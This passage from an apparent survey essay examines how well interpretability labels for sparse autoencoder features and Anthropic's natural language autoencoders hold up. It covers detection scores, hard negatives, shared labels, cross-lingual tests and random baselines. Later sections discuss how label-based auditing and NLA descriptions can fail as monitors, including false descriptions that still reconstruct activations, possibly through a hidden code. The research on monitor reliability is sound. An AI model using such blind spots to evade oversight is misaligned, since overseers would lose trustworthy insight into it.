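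*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested labels for a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that rebuilds the activations of many layers at once. Its judge accepted 88% of active tokens and rejected 92% of inactive ones. About 20 of the crosscoder's 1,536 features were active on a typical token, so the average feature was active on 1.3% of tokens. At that frequency, the formula implies that roughly 13% of the tokens the judge accepted would be active. The true figure is probably lower, because the test used the strongest active tokens, which are usually the easiest to recognize.

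A perfect result on a small test wouldn't prove that a label predicts activity reliably. A judge that uses the label and wrongly marks 3% of inactive texts as active still has about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 100 inactive texts. If the feature is active in one text per thousand, only about 3% of the texts that this judge marks as active would really be active.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which scores can detect a label that is too broad in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took correct labels for units in vision and language models, doubled the number of inputs each label applied to by adding random ones, and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001. Balanced accuracy fell by that much for only 54% of units, while the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), did so for more than 99%. The correlation score used in simulation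 did equally well on an ordinary sample of text, but it fell for only 60% of units on the usual mixture of top-activating and random texts.

Because many units are rarely active, balanced accuracy can hide an overly broad label. If a unit is active in one text per thousand and the label covers twice as many texts as it should, balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. But F1 is also misleading if the test set is balanced. In the example with 90% accuracy, F1 is 0.9 on the balanced test set and about 0.02 on ordinary text. Researchers need to test on text in its natural proportions or correct for how rare the feature is.

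These numbers matter to anyone who relies on the feature to detect the property in its label, even though you can find the texts that activate a feature without a label, by running the model. The feature was inactive on 9,990 of the 10,080 texts. If the judge was right that all 10,080 fit the label, anyone who took inactivity to mean that the property was absent would have been wrong on all 9,990.

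### Writing new texts to fit the label

Researchers can test a label by writing texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, then counting how many do. In 2024, EleutherAI ran this test on 300 labels for GPT-2 features. A language model read each label and wrote ten texts to match it. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts failed to activate the feature. This could be because the label left out something important, the model wrote poor examples, or the feature responds unreliably even to good ones.

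Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels, so that a poor label could not affect the result. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In preliminary trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

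The main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but among the 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6%) responded to five or fewer of ten new texts, and 23 (2%) responded to two or fewer. With only ten texts, a feature that responds to 80% of suitable texts would respond to five or fewer about 3% of the time. Chance may therefore explain some of the 82, but it is very unlikely to explain the 23.

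The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% for real activating examples. The feature might still depend on some detail that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. In that case a true label exists, but a label based on what people see in the examples would predict activity where there is none.

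The 6% may also be an underestimate for the SAE as a whole. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled because they were too rare or did not stay active when the surrounding text was shortened. Features that depend on a long context are probably harder to label than the ones that remained. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000.

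To test the label as well as the feature, *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) returns to writing texts from the label and compares them with random texts from a natural corpus. The label's "clarity" is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random one. One feature that responded to the expression "under someone's belt" was labelled "belt". The label did well when a judge rated natural texts, but it was too vague for writing new texts that would activate the feature.

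Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation on neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores had only slightly clearer labels than the rest. These neurons scored worse than the rest on "purity", which measures whether a neuron is strongly active only on the labeled concept. So choosing labels by their simulation scores would not have removed neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

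Testing a label on texts written to match it can miss a label that is too narrow, while detection with random inactive texts can miss one that is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it would do well on detection because few random texts contain the word. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but every text written to match it would activate the feature. A label that passes both tests is less likely to have either fault.

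### Whole documents and degrees of activity

Detection ignores how strongly a feature is active, while simulation requires predicting a number for every token. A method in between is to predict roughly how active the feature is in a whole document. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a detector of AI-written text whose decisions people can check. For each feature, the researchers sorted documents by the feature's highest activation on any token and divided them into several groups of increasing strength, plus one group where the feature was inactive. A language model wrote the label from ten documents. A judge read the label and guessed which group each of 50 other documents belonged to. The score was the rank correlation between the guessed and true groups, and the strictest versions of the detector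 kept only features that scored above 0.7 or 0.85.

Dugan and colleagues then tested whether a language model could use the labels. They gave it a document and the label of one active feature, and asked it to rewrite the document without the labeled property. The rewriting changed the targeted feature more than the others, and in all six comparisons the targeted features changed more when the detector used only features that scored above 0.7. This is good evidence that the score measures something real. But inactive documents make up only one of the groups in the scoring test, so it has the same weakness with rare features as a balanced test. Many of the high-scoring labels that mattered most to the detector were also very simple, such as "the word 'thorough'", and a high score is probably easier to get for a single word than for an abstract property.

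A high score on any of these tests shows that the label correlates with the component's activity on the kind of text tested, but the label may fit other kinds of text less well. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labels to search collections of documents. They picked the features whose labels matched a query, such as "model stuck in repetitive loop", and ranked documents by how active those features were. When they wrote new labels from chat logs and from the Pile, the search worked better on collections similar to those sources. The features had not changed, so the improvement came from labels that suited the text better.

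A label can also be wrong in a way that no test on the same corpus will reveal. Dugan and colleagues describe an imaginary feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" only follows "Hello" in the corpus, the labeler will probably write "the word 'Tom'", and that label will get a perfect score. To find the mistake, somebody would have to write a text in which "Tom" follows a different word. To see how common such mistakes are, Dugan and colleagues did an informal check in which language models turned some of their labels into exact search patterns, and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half of the labels were almost perfect, with an F1 score of at least 0.995. The other half were too broad to varying degrees.

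## Does the label hold on hard cases: similar features, new wording, other languages?

Detection tests that use random inactive texts score broad labels too highly, and hard negatives can make the tests much stricter. Suppose a feature is active in one text per thousand, but its label fits ten per thousand, including the active one. With 100 random inactive texts, a judge that applies the label perfectly will have a balanced accuracy of about 0.995. If all 100 were instead hard negatives that fit the label, the same judge would get every one of them wrong, and its balanced accuracy would fall to 0.5.

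### Finding close negatives

Random texts do reveal that some labels are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents another purpose-trained labeler, describes two features with faulty labels on Neuronpedia. One label was about instructions for web development, but the feature responded to code in the programming language Dart, including names such as "package:flutter". The other label was "third-person singular verbs", but the feature was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, texts written to match the Neuronpedia label failed to activate the feature. Random texts would have exposed the second label, because third-person singular verbs are common. They would probably have missed the first, because few random texts are about web development. Labels such as "deception" resemble the first case, since deception is rare in random texts and they will seldom show that the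 label is too broad.

A tester can write hard negatives or search for them. In 2024, EleutherAI considered having a language model write them but noted that models were not good at producing text that almost contains a concept. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead use similarity to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. They also changed the labeler. It writes labels in a structured format with separate components, which suits features with more than one meaning, and refines them over several rounds of tree search. They report that the format and the tree search both improved the labels, and that scoring against close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

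Correcting a label once may not be enough. The feature in this example is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If its label is too broad, the close negative "please stop here" might lead a labeler to replace it with one that is too narrow, "'stop' after 'don't'". A branching search can go back and try a different revision, such as "'stop' after a negated verb".

A label's score on close negatives depends on how close they are, so it can fall from 0.95 to 0.6 without any change in the label or the feature. Neither score measures how often the label would be wrong on ordinary text. A revised label also needs testing on negatives that the labeler did not see during the revision. Otherwise, its score may have improved only because the label now has exceptions for the sentences the labeler saw.

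### When many features share a label

Hard negatives can also come from other features. In 2024, EleutherAI took counterexamples from features whose dictionary directions were similar to that of the feature being tested. But similar features are often active on the same text, so a text taken from one may not be a negative for the other. EleutherAI's method did not fully account for this.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, asks whether a reader can tell from a label which feature it belongs to. McCann uses 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand for an earlier project, taken from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. These features have only 235 distinct labels. About 82% of them share their label with at least one other feature, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns".

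McCann measures the resulting ambiguity in bits. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits, or between nine and ten yes-or-no questions. If n features have the same label, somebody who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. The average over all features is

H = Σ (nₐ / 722) · log₂ nₐ ≈ 2.85 bits,

where nₐ is the number of features with label a. So a typical label supplies 6.65 of the 9.5 bits and leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" is responsible for about 0.93 of the 2.85 bits, almost a third.

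These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because McCann calculates as if a feature's model and layer were unknown, and anyone who looks up a feature already knows both. Still, the 101 "plural nouns" features average five or six at each of 18 sites, and ten features labeled "she" are all at a single site. The sample is also far from random. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, so labels in a whole dictionary may overlap much less. But McCann counts only identical wording as overlap, so "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different labels. McCann expects labels written by language models to overlap even more, but did not test this. Such labels are often longer, so exact repeats may be rarer even when the meaning is just as vague.

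The people who wrote these labels often knew details that the labels leave out. They added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of the notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Some "plural nouns" features have notes about algebra, scientific writing or several languages. A database that stores only the short labels loses this information.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to measure whether a label separates a feature from its neighbors. For a feature f, the tester finds the k features that are most often active on the same texts as f. For each neighbor g, the tester draws pairs of texts: t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f. The judge reads f's label and estimates, for each text, the probability that f is active. The score is the share of pairs in which

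J(t⁺) > J(t⁻),

where J is the judge's estimate, averaged over the k neighbors. Imagine that f is active on plural nouns in algebra and g on plural nouns in stories. Given the label "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer "the roots of both equations" to "the dogs in the yard", so the score will be close to 0.5. With "plural nouns in algebra", it should approach 1. McCann suggests eight neighbors and four pairs for each, or 32 comparisons per feature.

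The score has not yet been tested on real labels, and two problems are foreseeable. If two features are active on exactly the same texts, no pairs exist and the score is undefined, even though the features overlap completely. If they are active on almost the same texts, the pairs come from the few places where they differ, which may be mostly weak activity that no short label could predict. McCann also offers a correction that takes less work, which divides a label's detection score by the number of features with the same label. That would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, and a labeler could avoid the penalty by adding any word that made the label unique.

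One objection is that a label can be true without being unique, since "plural nouns" may correctly describe all 101 features. McCann accepts this and notes that some overlap may be harmless, for instance if representing the same concept in several layers serves a function in the model.

Whether it matters that a label fits only one feature depends on how the label is used. If an auditor sees that a feature labeled "plural nouns" is active and concludes that the text contains a plural noun, it makes no difference that 100 other features would have supported the same conclusion. But if the feature is inactive, the auditor can't conclude that the text has no plural nouns, because another feature with the same label may be active. Similarly, a developer who ablates one of several features labeled "deception" may see no change because the others remain, as happened with the three interchangeable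 features in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Uniqueness matters most for explanations of how a model works. The explanation that a model uses "the plural nouns feature" to choose a verb is incomplete without identifying which one, and researchers who try to replicate the result using another feature with the same label may fail for that reason alone.

### Words that accompany reasoning

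Some labels also imply that wording shouldn't matter. A feature that represents reasoning should be active on an argument however it is phrased, and inactive on text that only uses phrases typical of reasoning. But the test has to fit the label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should stay active when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for a particular word need not.

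Several research groups have looked for reasoning features by running a model on step-by-step solutions and on other text, then keeping the features that are much more active on the solutions. But step-by-step solutions also contain many more words such as "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these features follow the reasoning or the words. They used 22 configurations, each combining a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The reasoning texts were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or reasoned answers to general questions, and the other texts came from the Pile. In each configuration they kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation.

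In the first test, researchers found the tokens on which each candidate feature was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried several arrangements, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a short phrase along with the words that usually come before it. In each arrangement, between 45% and 90% of the candidates were more active with the insertion than without it.

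That range includes small effects. The lowest category starts at d = 0.2, where two bell curves overlap by about 92%, and each feature's category is based on the insertion method that worked best for it. In the 14 configurations that used the three main models, about 74% of candidates reached at least the lowest category, and 44% showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8). A few words were therefore enough to raise activity strongly for close to half of the candidates, but it would be wrong to say that most candidates simply detect a few words.

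The second test was for candidate features that barely responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro looked at texts that activated the feature and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote texts that fit the proposal but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased the most strongly activating reasoning texts, keeping the argument but changing the wording. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below one twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

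Gemini then used the results to classify each feature. It classified none of the 248 features in this test as genuine reasoning features, and rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out". Others responded to the formal style of textbook problems, with phrases like "We are given". Strengthening three of the original candidates did not improve Gemma 3 12B's reasoning either. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, though strengthening any feature too much can damage a model's output.

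Ma and colleagues suggest that the way SAEs are trained favors such cues. In their simplified model, the activations on a reasoning text are

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a direction for a cue such as "wait", and g is a random vector spread over many other directions, standing for all the ways of carrying out an argument. An SAE with a penalty λ on the sum of its feature strengths shrinks each strength by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Take a = b = 1, spread g over 100 directions, and set λ/2 to 0.3. The cue has a strength of 1 and keeps 0.7 of it. The rest of the activation has the same total energy (the sum of its squared strengths), but each direction has a typical strength of only 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero and less than 0.1% of that energy survives. The SAE has a clear feature for "wait" and almost nothing for the reasoning. This describes an idealized SAE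 whose dictionary already contains the right directions, so it offers a possible reason for the experimental results without showing that real training works this way.

Someone could defend the label "reasoning" in several ways. Words such as "therefore" often appear in arguments, so a feature that detected reasoning well might still react when somebody inserts them at random. The second test also looked for exceptions without measuring how common they are. A feature that was active on 95% of reasoning texts and 1% of others would be a useful detector, but a determined search might still find three reasoning texts where it was inactive and three other texts where it was active. And since no feature passed, it is hard to know how good a feature would have to be to pass.

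A defender of the label could also object to the texts, which were only 64 tokens long. A passage that begins "I need to figure out" may be part of a search for a solution, while a polished paraphrase presents a finished one, so the paraphrase might keep the logic but remove what the feature represents. A model also isn't necessarily reasoning when it reads an argument, so a feature for the model's own reasoning might correctly be inactive on some of these texts.

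I find these replies stronger as a defense of the features than of the label.

The features may well be useful for detecting worked solutions, but a narrower label such as "phrases that introduce a worked solution" would explain both their activity and the exceptions found using Gemini. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A model could still represent reasoning across many features, or in a feature that mixes it with cues.

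### A different corpus, a different label

Researchers had seen labels change with the choice of text well before SAEs became popular. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels were about characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

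Other neurons showed the same problem. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which nobody would expect to stand for anything. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

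Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and within a region, sentences on similar subjects lie close together. The ten sentences farthest along any direction tend to come from one edge of the region, so they are often close together and share a subject. Because each dataset has a different edge, the shared subject changes from one dataset to another.

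Some neurons did have a more general meaning. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and tokens, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets. That is still much more than chance would produce, but it means that most of the patterns depended on the kind of text.

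The illusion may be weaker for SAE features than for BERT's neurons, because SAE features are sparse and have a strength for every token, while the neurons gave a single number for a whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets, and this remedy applies to both.

### The same sentence in another script

A change of language is an especially large change of corpus, and most labels come from mainly English examples. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian to separate the effects of language, script and wording. Serbian has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert one to the other by fixed rules without losing anything, so two versions of a sentence can differ only in script.

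Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian, and added a Latin-script version of the Serbian ones. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the sentences, and native speakers checked the results. Karne recorded which SAE features of Gemma 3 27B were active on the last token of each text. To compare two texts, Karne divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This overlap averaged 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 between an English sentence and its paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian.

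The overlap averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, which is written in a different script, compared with 0.13 between unrelated sentences. If each text activates 15 features, the paraphrases share about eight and the unrelated sentences share three or four. Much of what the SAE represents therefore carries over between languages.

Individual features were less dependable. Karne selected features active on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, with Neuronpedia labels that described content, such as "political leaders". If such labels are true, the features should also be active on other forms of the same sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they were not.

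| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, features missed the Serbian sentences about four times as often as the English paraphrases. Part of that gap arises because every selected feature had already responded to the sentence in English and Russian, which favored those languages, so Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because neither script was used in the selection. Features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin at layer 53 (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), but missed the two scripts almost equally often at layer 16.

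The order of the columns matches how common each form probably is in training data. In a large web archive, English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian websites use Latin script more often than Cyrillic. This fits the idea that a model's features respond most reliably to the forms that appear most often in its training data, though Karne did not test that directly.

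Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, and a manual check found that the labels mostly fit the features' own top examples, so the fault does not seem to lie with one careless labeler. "Political leaders" is a reasonable description of its feature's top examples, but it doesn't specify a language and misleads readers who assume it holds in all of them. Karne suggests showing labelers examples from several languages, or having databases flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences.

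A miss can be less serious than it looks for someone monitoring a model. Karne examined only the last token, so a feature counted as missing may have been active earlier in the sentence, for instance on the politician's name. A more general feature may also have been active in its place, in which case the model still represented the content. However, an auditor who watched only the labeled feature on the last token would still have missed the content.

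## Can a label score well without being true?

A high detection score doesn't show that the model learned what a label describes if labels on components that nobody would expect to mean anything score as well as ordinary ones. Comparing against those labels is a tougher test than comparing against a judge that guesses, which scores about 0.5 and is easy to beat.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

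Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One random version was the published copy of each model from before training. For two others, they replaced the trained model's weight matrices with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network, and the other replaced them too.

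They also made a control on which labels ought to fail. They took the trained model and gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so "dog" in one sentence had nothing in common with "dog" in the next.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features of each SAE and judged them by fuzzing, the test with bracketed tokens. Heap and colleagues scored the labels by the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, as in earlier work on single-layer models.

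Most of these labels were probably true, at least as claims about activity. A random network still receives real text, and except in the control, a token has the same embedding wherever it appears. Suppose the input to a network is x = Dz, where D is a set of directions and only a few of the strengths z differ from zero. A random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths are the same and still mostly zero, so an SAE can find them. It may well find a feature for "dog", and the label "the word 'dog'" will be correct. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions between the multiplications. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that these functions don't destroy the structure and may sharpen it, though they leave open which effect matters more in a language model.

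Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random network does carry out a simple computation, and that an SAE may describe it faithfully. But their result shows that a good average score is not enough to conclude that training produced the SAE's features, let alone that the model uses them for anything.

The features did differ in a way that the label scores missed. For each feature, Heap and colleagues looked at its most strongly activating texts, worked out the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t, and calculated the entropy

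H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

The entropy of a feature's activity across tokens is 0 if the feature is active only on "dog", and 3 bits if it is equally active on eight different tokens. This entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features, but stayed low in random models. An SAE on a random model can therefore score well with a dictionary of simple word detectors.

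The study covers only one family of models. It also compares averages over 100 features, so a particular label on a trained model may still deserve its score. The result may depend on the kind of data too. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. In ordinary text, many of the patterns people have words for are already present in the tokens. But a network has to compute a pattern like a knight fork, because it isn't present in any single move.

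### Autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and making part of the SAE random. In one version, they froze the dictionary directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In the third, they froze the encoder directions, which determine the texts that activate each feature, at random values and trained the thresholds and the dictionary.

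The table shows results for one common SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary held near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. In the probing test, researchers pick the single feature that best separates texts with some property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measure how accurately that feature classifies new texts. Random guessing would score 0.5. In the editing test, they replace some of the features active on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

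Korznikov and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label 200 features of each SAE and test the labels on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts. In their main comparison, a partly random SAE scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for the trained one. The scores were 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. They conclude that none of these tests is enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

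The headline figures make the random versions look somewhat better than they are. The 0.69 and the 0.73 in the table belong to different SAEs, and neither matched the trained SAE on both tests. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The tests may also be too noisy to measure small gaps. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that scores varied more between repetitions than researchers had assumed.

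For labels, it matters which half of the SAE is random. A label such as "words expressing kindness", close to one that Korznikov and colleagues report, describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. In the two versions with a restricted dictionary, the encoder could still learn, so such a feature could be active on exactly the right words and its label would deserve a high score. But the label would probably be wrong about the feature's effect. If the feature's direction is random, there is no reason to expect that adding it to the activations would make a model kinder.

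The version with a frozen encoder is therefore the fairest test of whether labels score well on meaningless activity. Its scores were lower, with only about 30% of features above 0.7. That is still a lot for untrained directions, but it fits with the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw in the top sentences for random directions.

The limit of 0.8 is also fairly loose. A direction of length 1 that keeps 0.8 of its starting direction can still have a learned component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would be a close match. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so their argument still holds in a weaker form.

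They also trained SAEs on artificial activations, for which they knew the true directions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, and each SAE had exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An SAE can evidently reconstruct activations quite well using features that mostly don't match the true directions.

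### Describing one moment in words

This gap between rebuilding an activation and finding out what it consists of matters even more for natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published in May 2026. An NLA has a text description where an SAE has a list of feature strengths. A verbalizer turns the activations h at one token into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an estimate ĥ. Training makes the average of

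‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor sees only the description, so whatever it gets right about h must have come through the text.

Each of these NLA descriptions covers the model's state at a single token of a single text, whereas all the labels discussed so far belong to components. A label such as "closing brackets in LaTeX" applies to a feature wherever it is active, so anyone can test it on new text. An NLA description can't be tested this way because it applies to only one text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, explains that nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so Anthropic counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

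Both halves of the system are copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where the activations come from. The verbalizer receives the activations in place of a token's embedding in a fixed prompt. It was not trained on such inputs, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which both halves are trained on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be paying attention to at the end of each of many text snippets. At this stage the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor rebuild the activations, which raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

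The method has led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before any obvious cue in the prompt, as if the model had classified the user as a non-native English speaker. So Anthropic's researchers looked for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

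Descriptions can also pass a causal test. At the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, the NLA described Claude as planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words such as "carrot", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering Claude with the difference between the two outputs made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

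But the descriptions also contain many false statements. The NLA's description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. For Claude Opus 4.6, a judge found that 64% of the claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and repetition rather than trust individual statements.

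### When the first descriptions are false

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that started with false ones would have to stop producing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a follow-up experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that changed only the warm-start descriptions. The researchers told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related to them but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

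After the warm start, the NLA with false descriptions explained 33% of the variance, compared with 61% for a normal NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning, it explained 68%, compared with 70% for the normal one, but its descriptions had hardly become more truthful. Claude Opus 4.8 split this NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims, compared each claim with the text, and rated 99.3% of the claims implausible.

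The normal NLA was also unreliable. Only 7.6% of its claims were plausible, and reinforcement learning had lowered that figure from 21% after the warm start. On Claude, by contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The Qwen experiment used a small, older model and only 20,000 documents, so its percentages probably don't carry over to larger systems. The Claude Opus 4.6 version made far more true claims but explained less of the variance (61%), although figures for different models aren't strictly comparable.

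The researchers offer two explanations for how such false text can rebuild an activation so well. One is that a few true statements account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to lie, it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, matters most for reconstruction. In a side experiment, the researchers kept only that final paragraph in the warm-start descriptions, and the resulting NLA explained 67% of the variance.

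The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If a certain kind of text regularly leads to a certain kind of false claim, the reconstructor can learn the connection and infer the activation from the claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. That makes a code based on word choice unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one based on the false claims themselves, because a false claim about Portuguese fishing villages survives translation. The side experiment supports the first explanation more directly, though both could be correct.

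In another part of the follow-up, the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 training steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up limited space without helping the reconstructor distinguish activations. A false claim that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

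Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this as a general objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar system. Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Picking one of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and a paragraph can hold far more than that, so most of the paragraph can be false and the activation can still be identified. Chalnev took the result mainly as a sign that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good.

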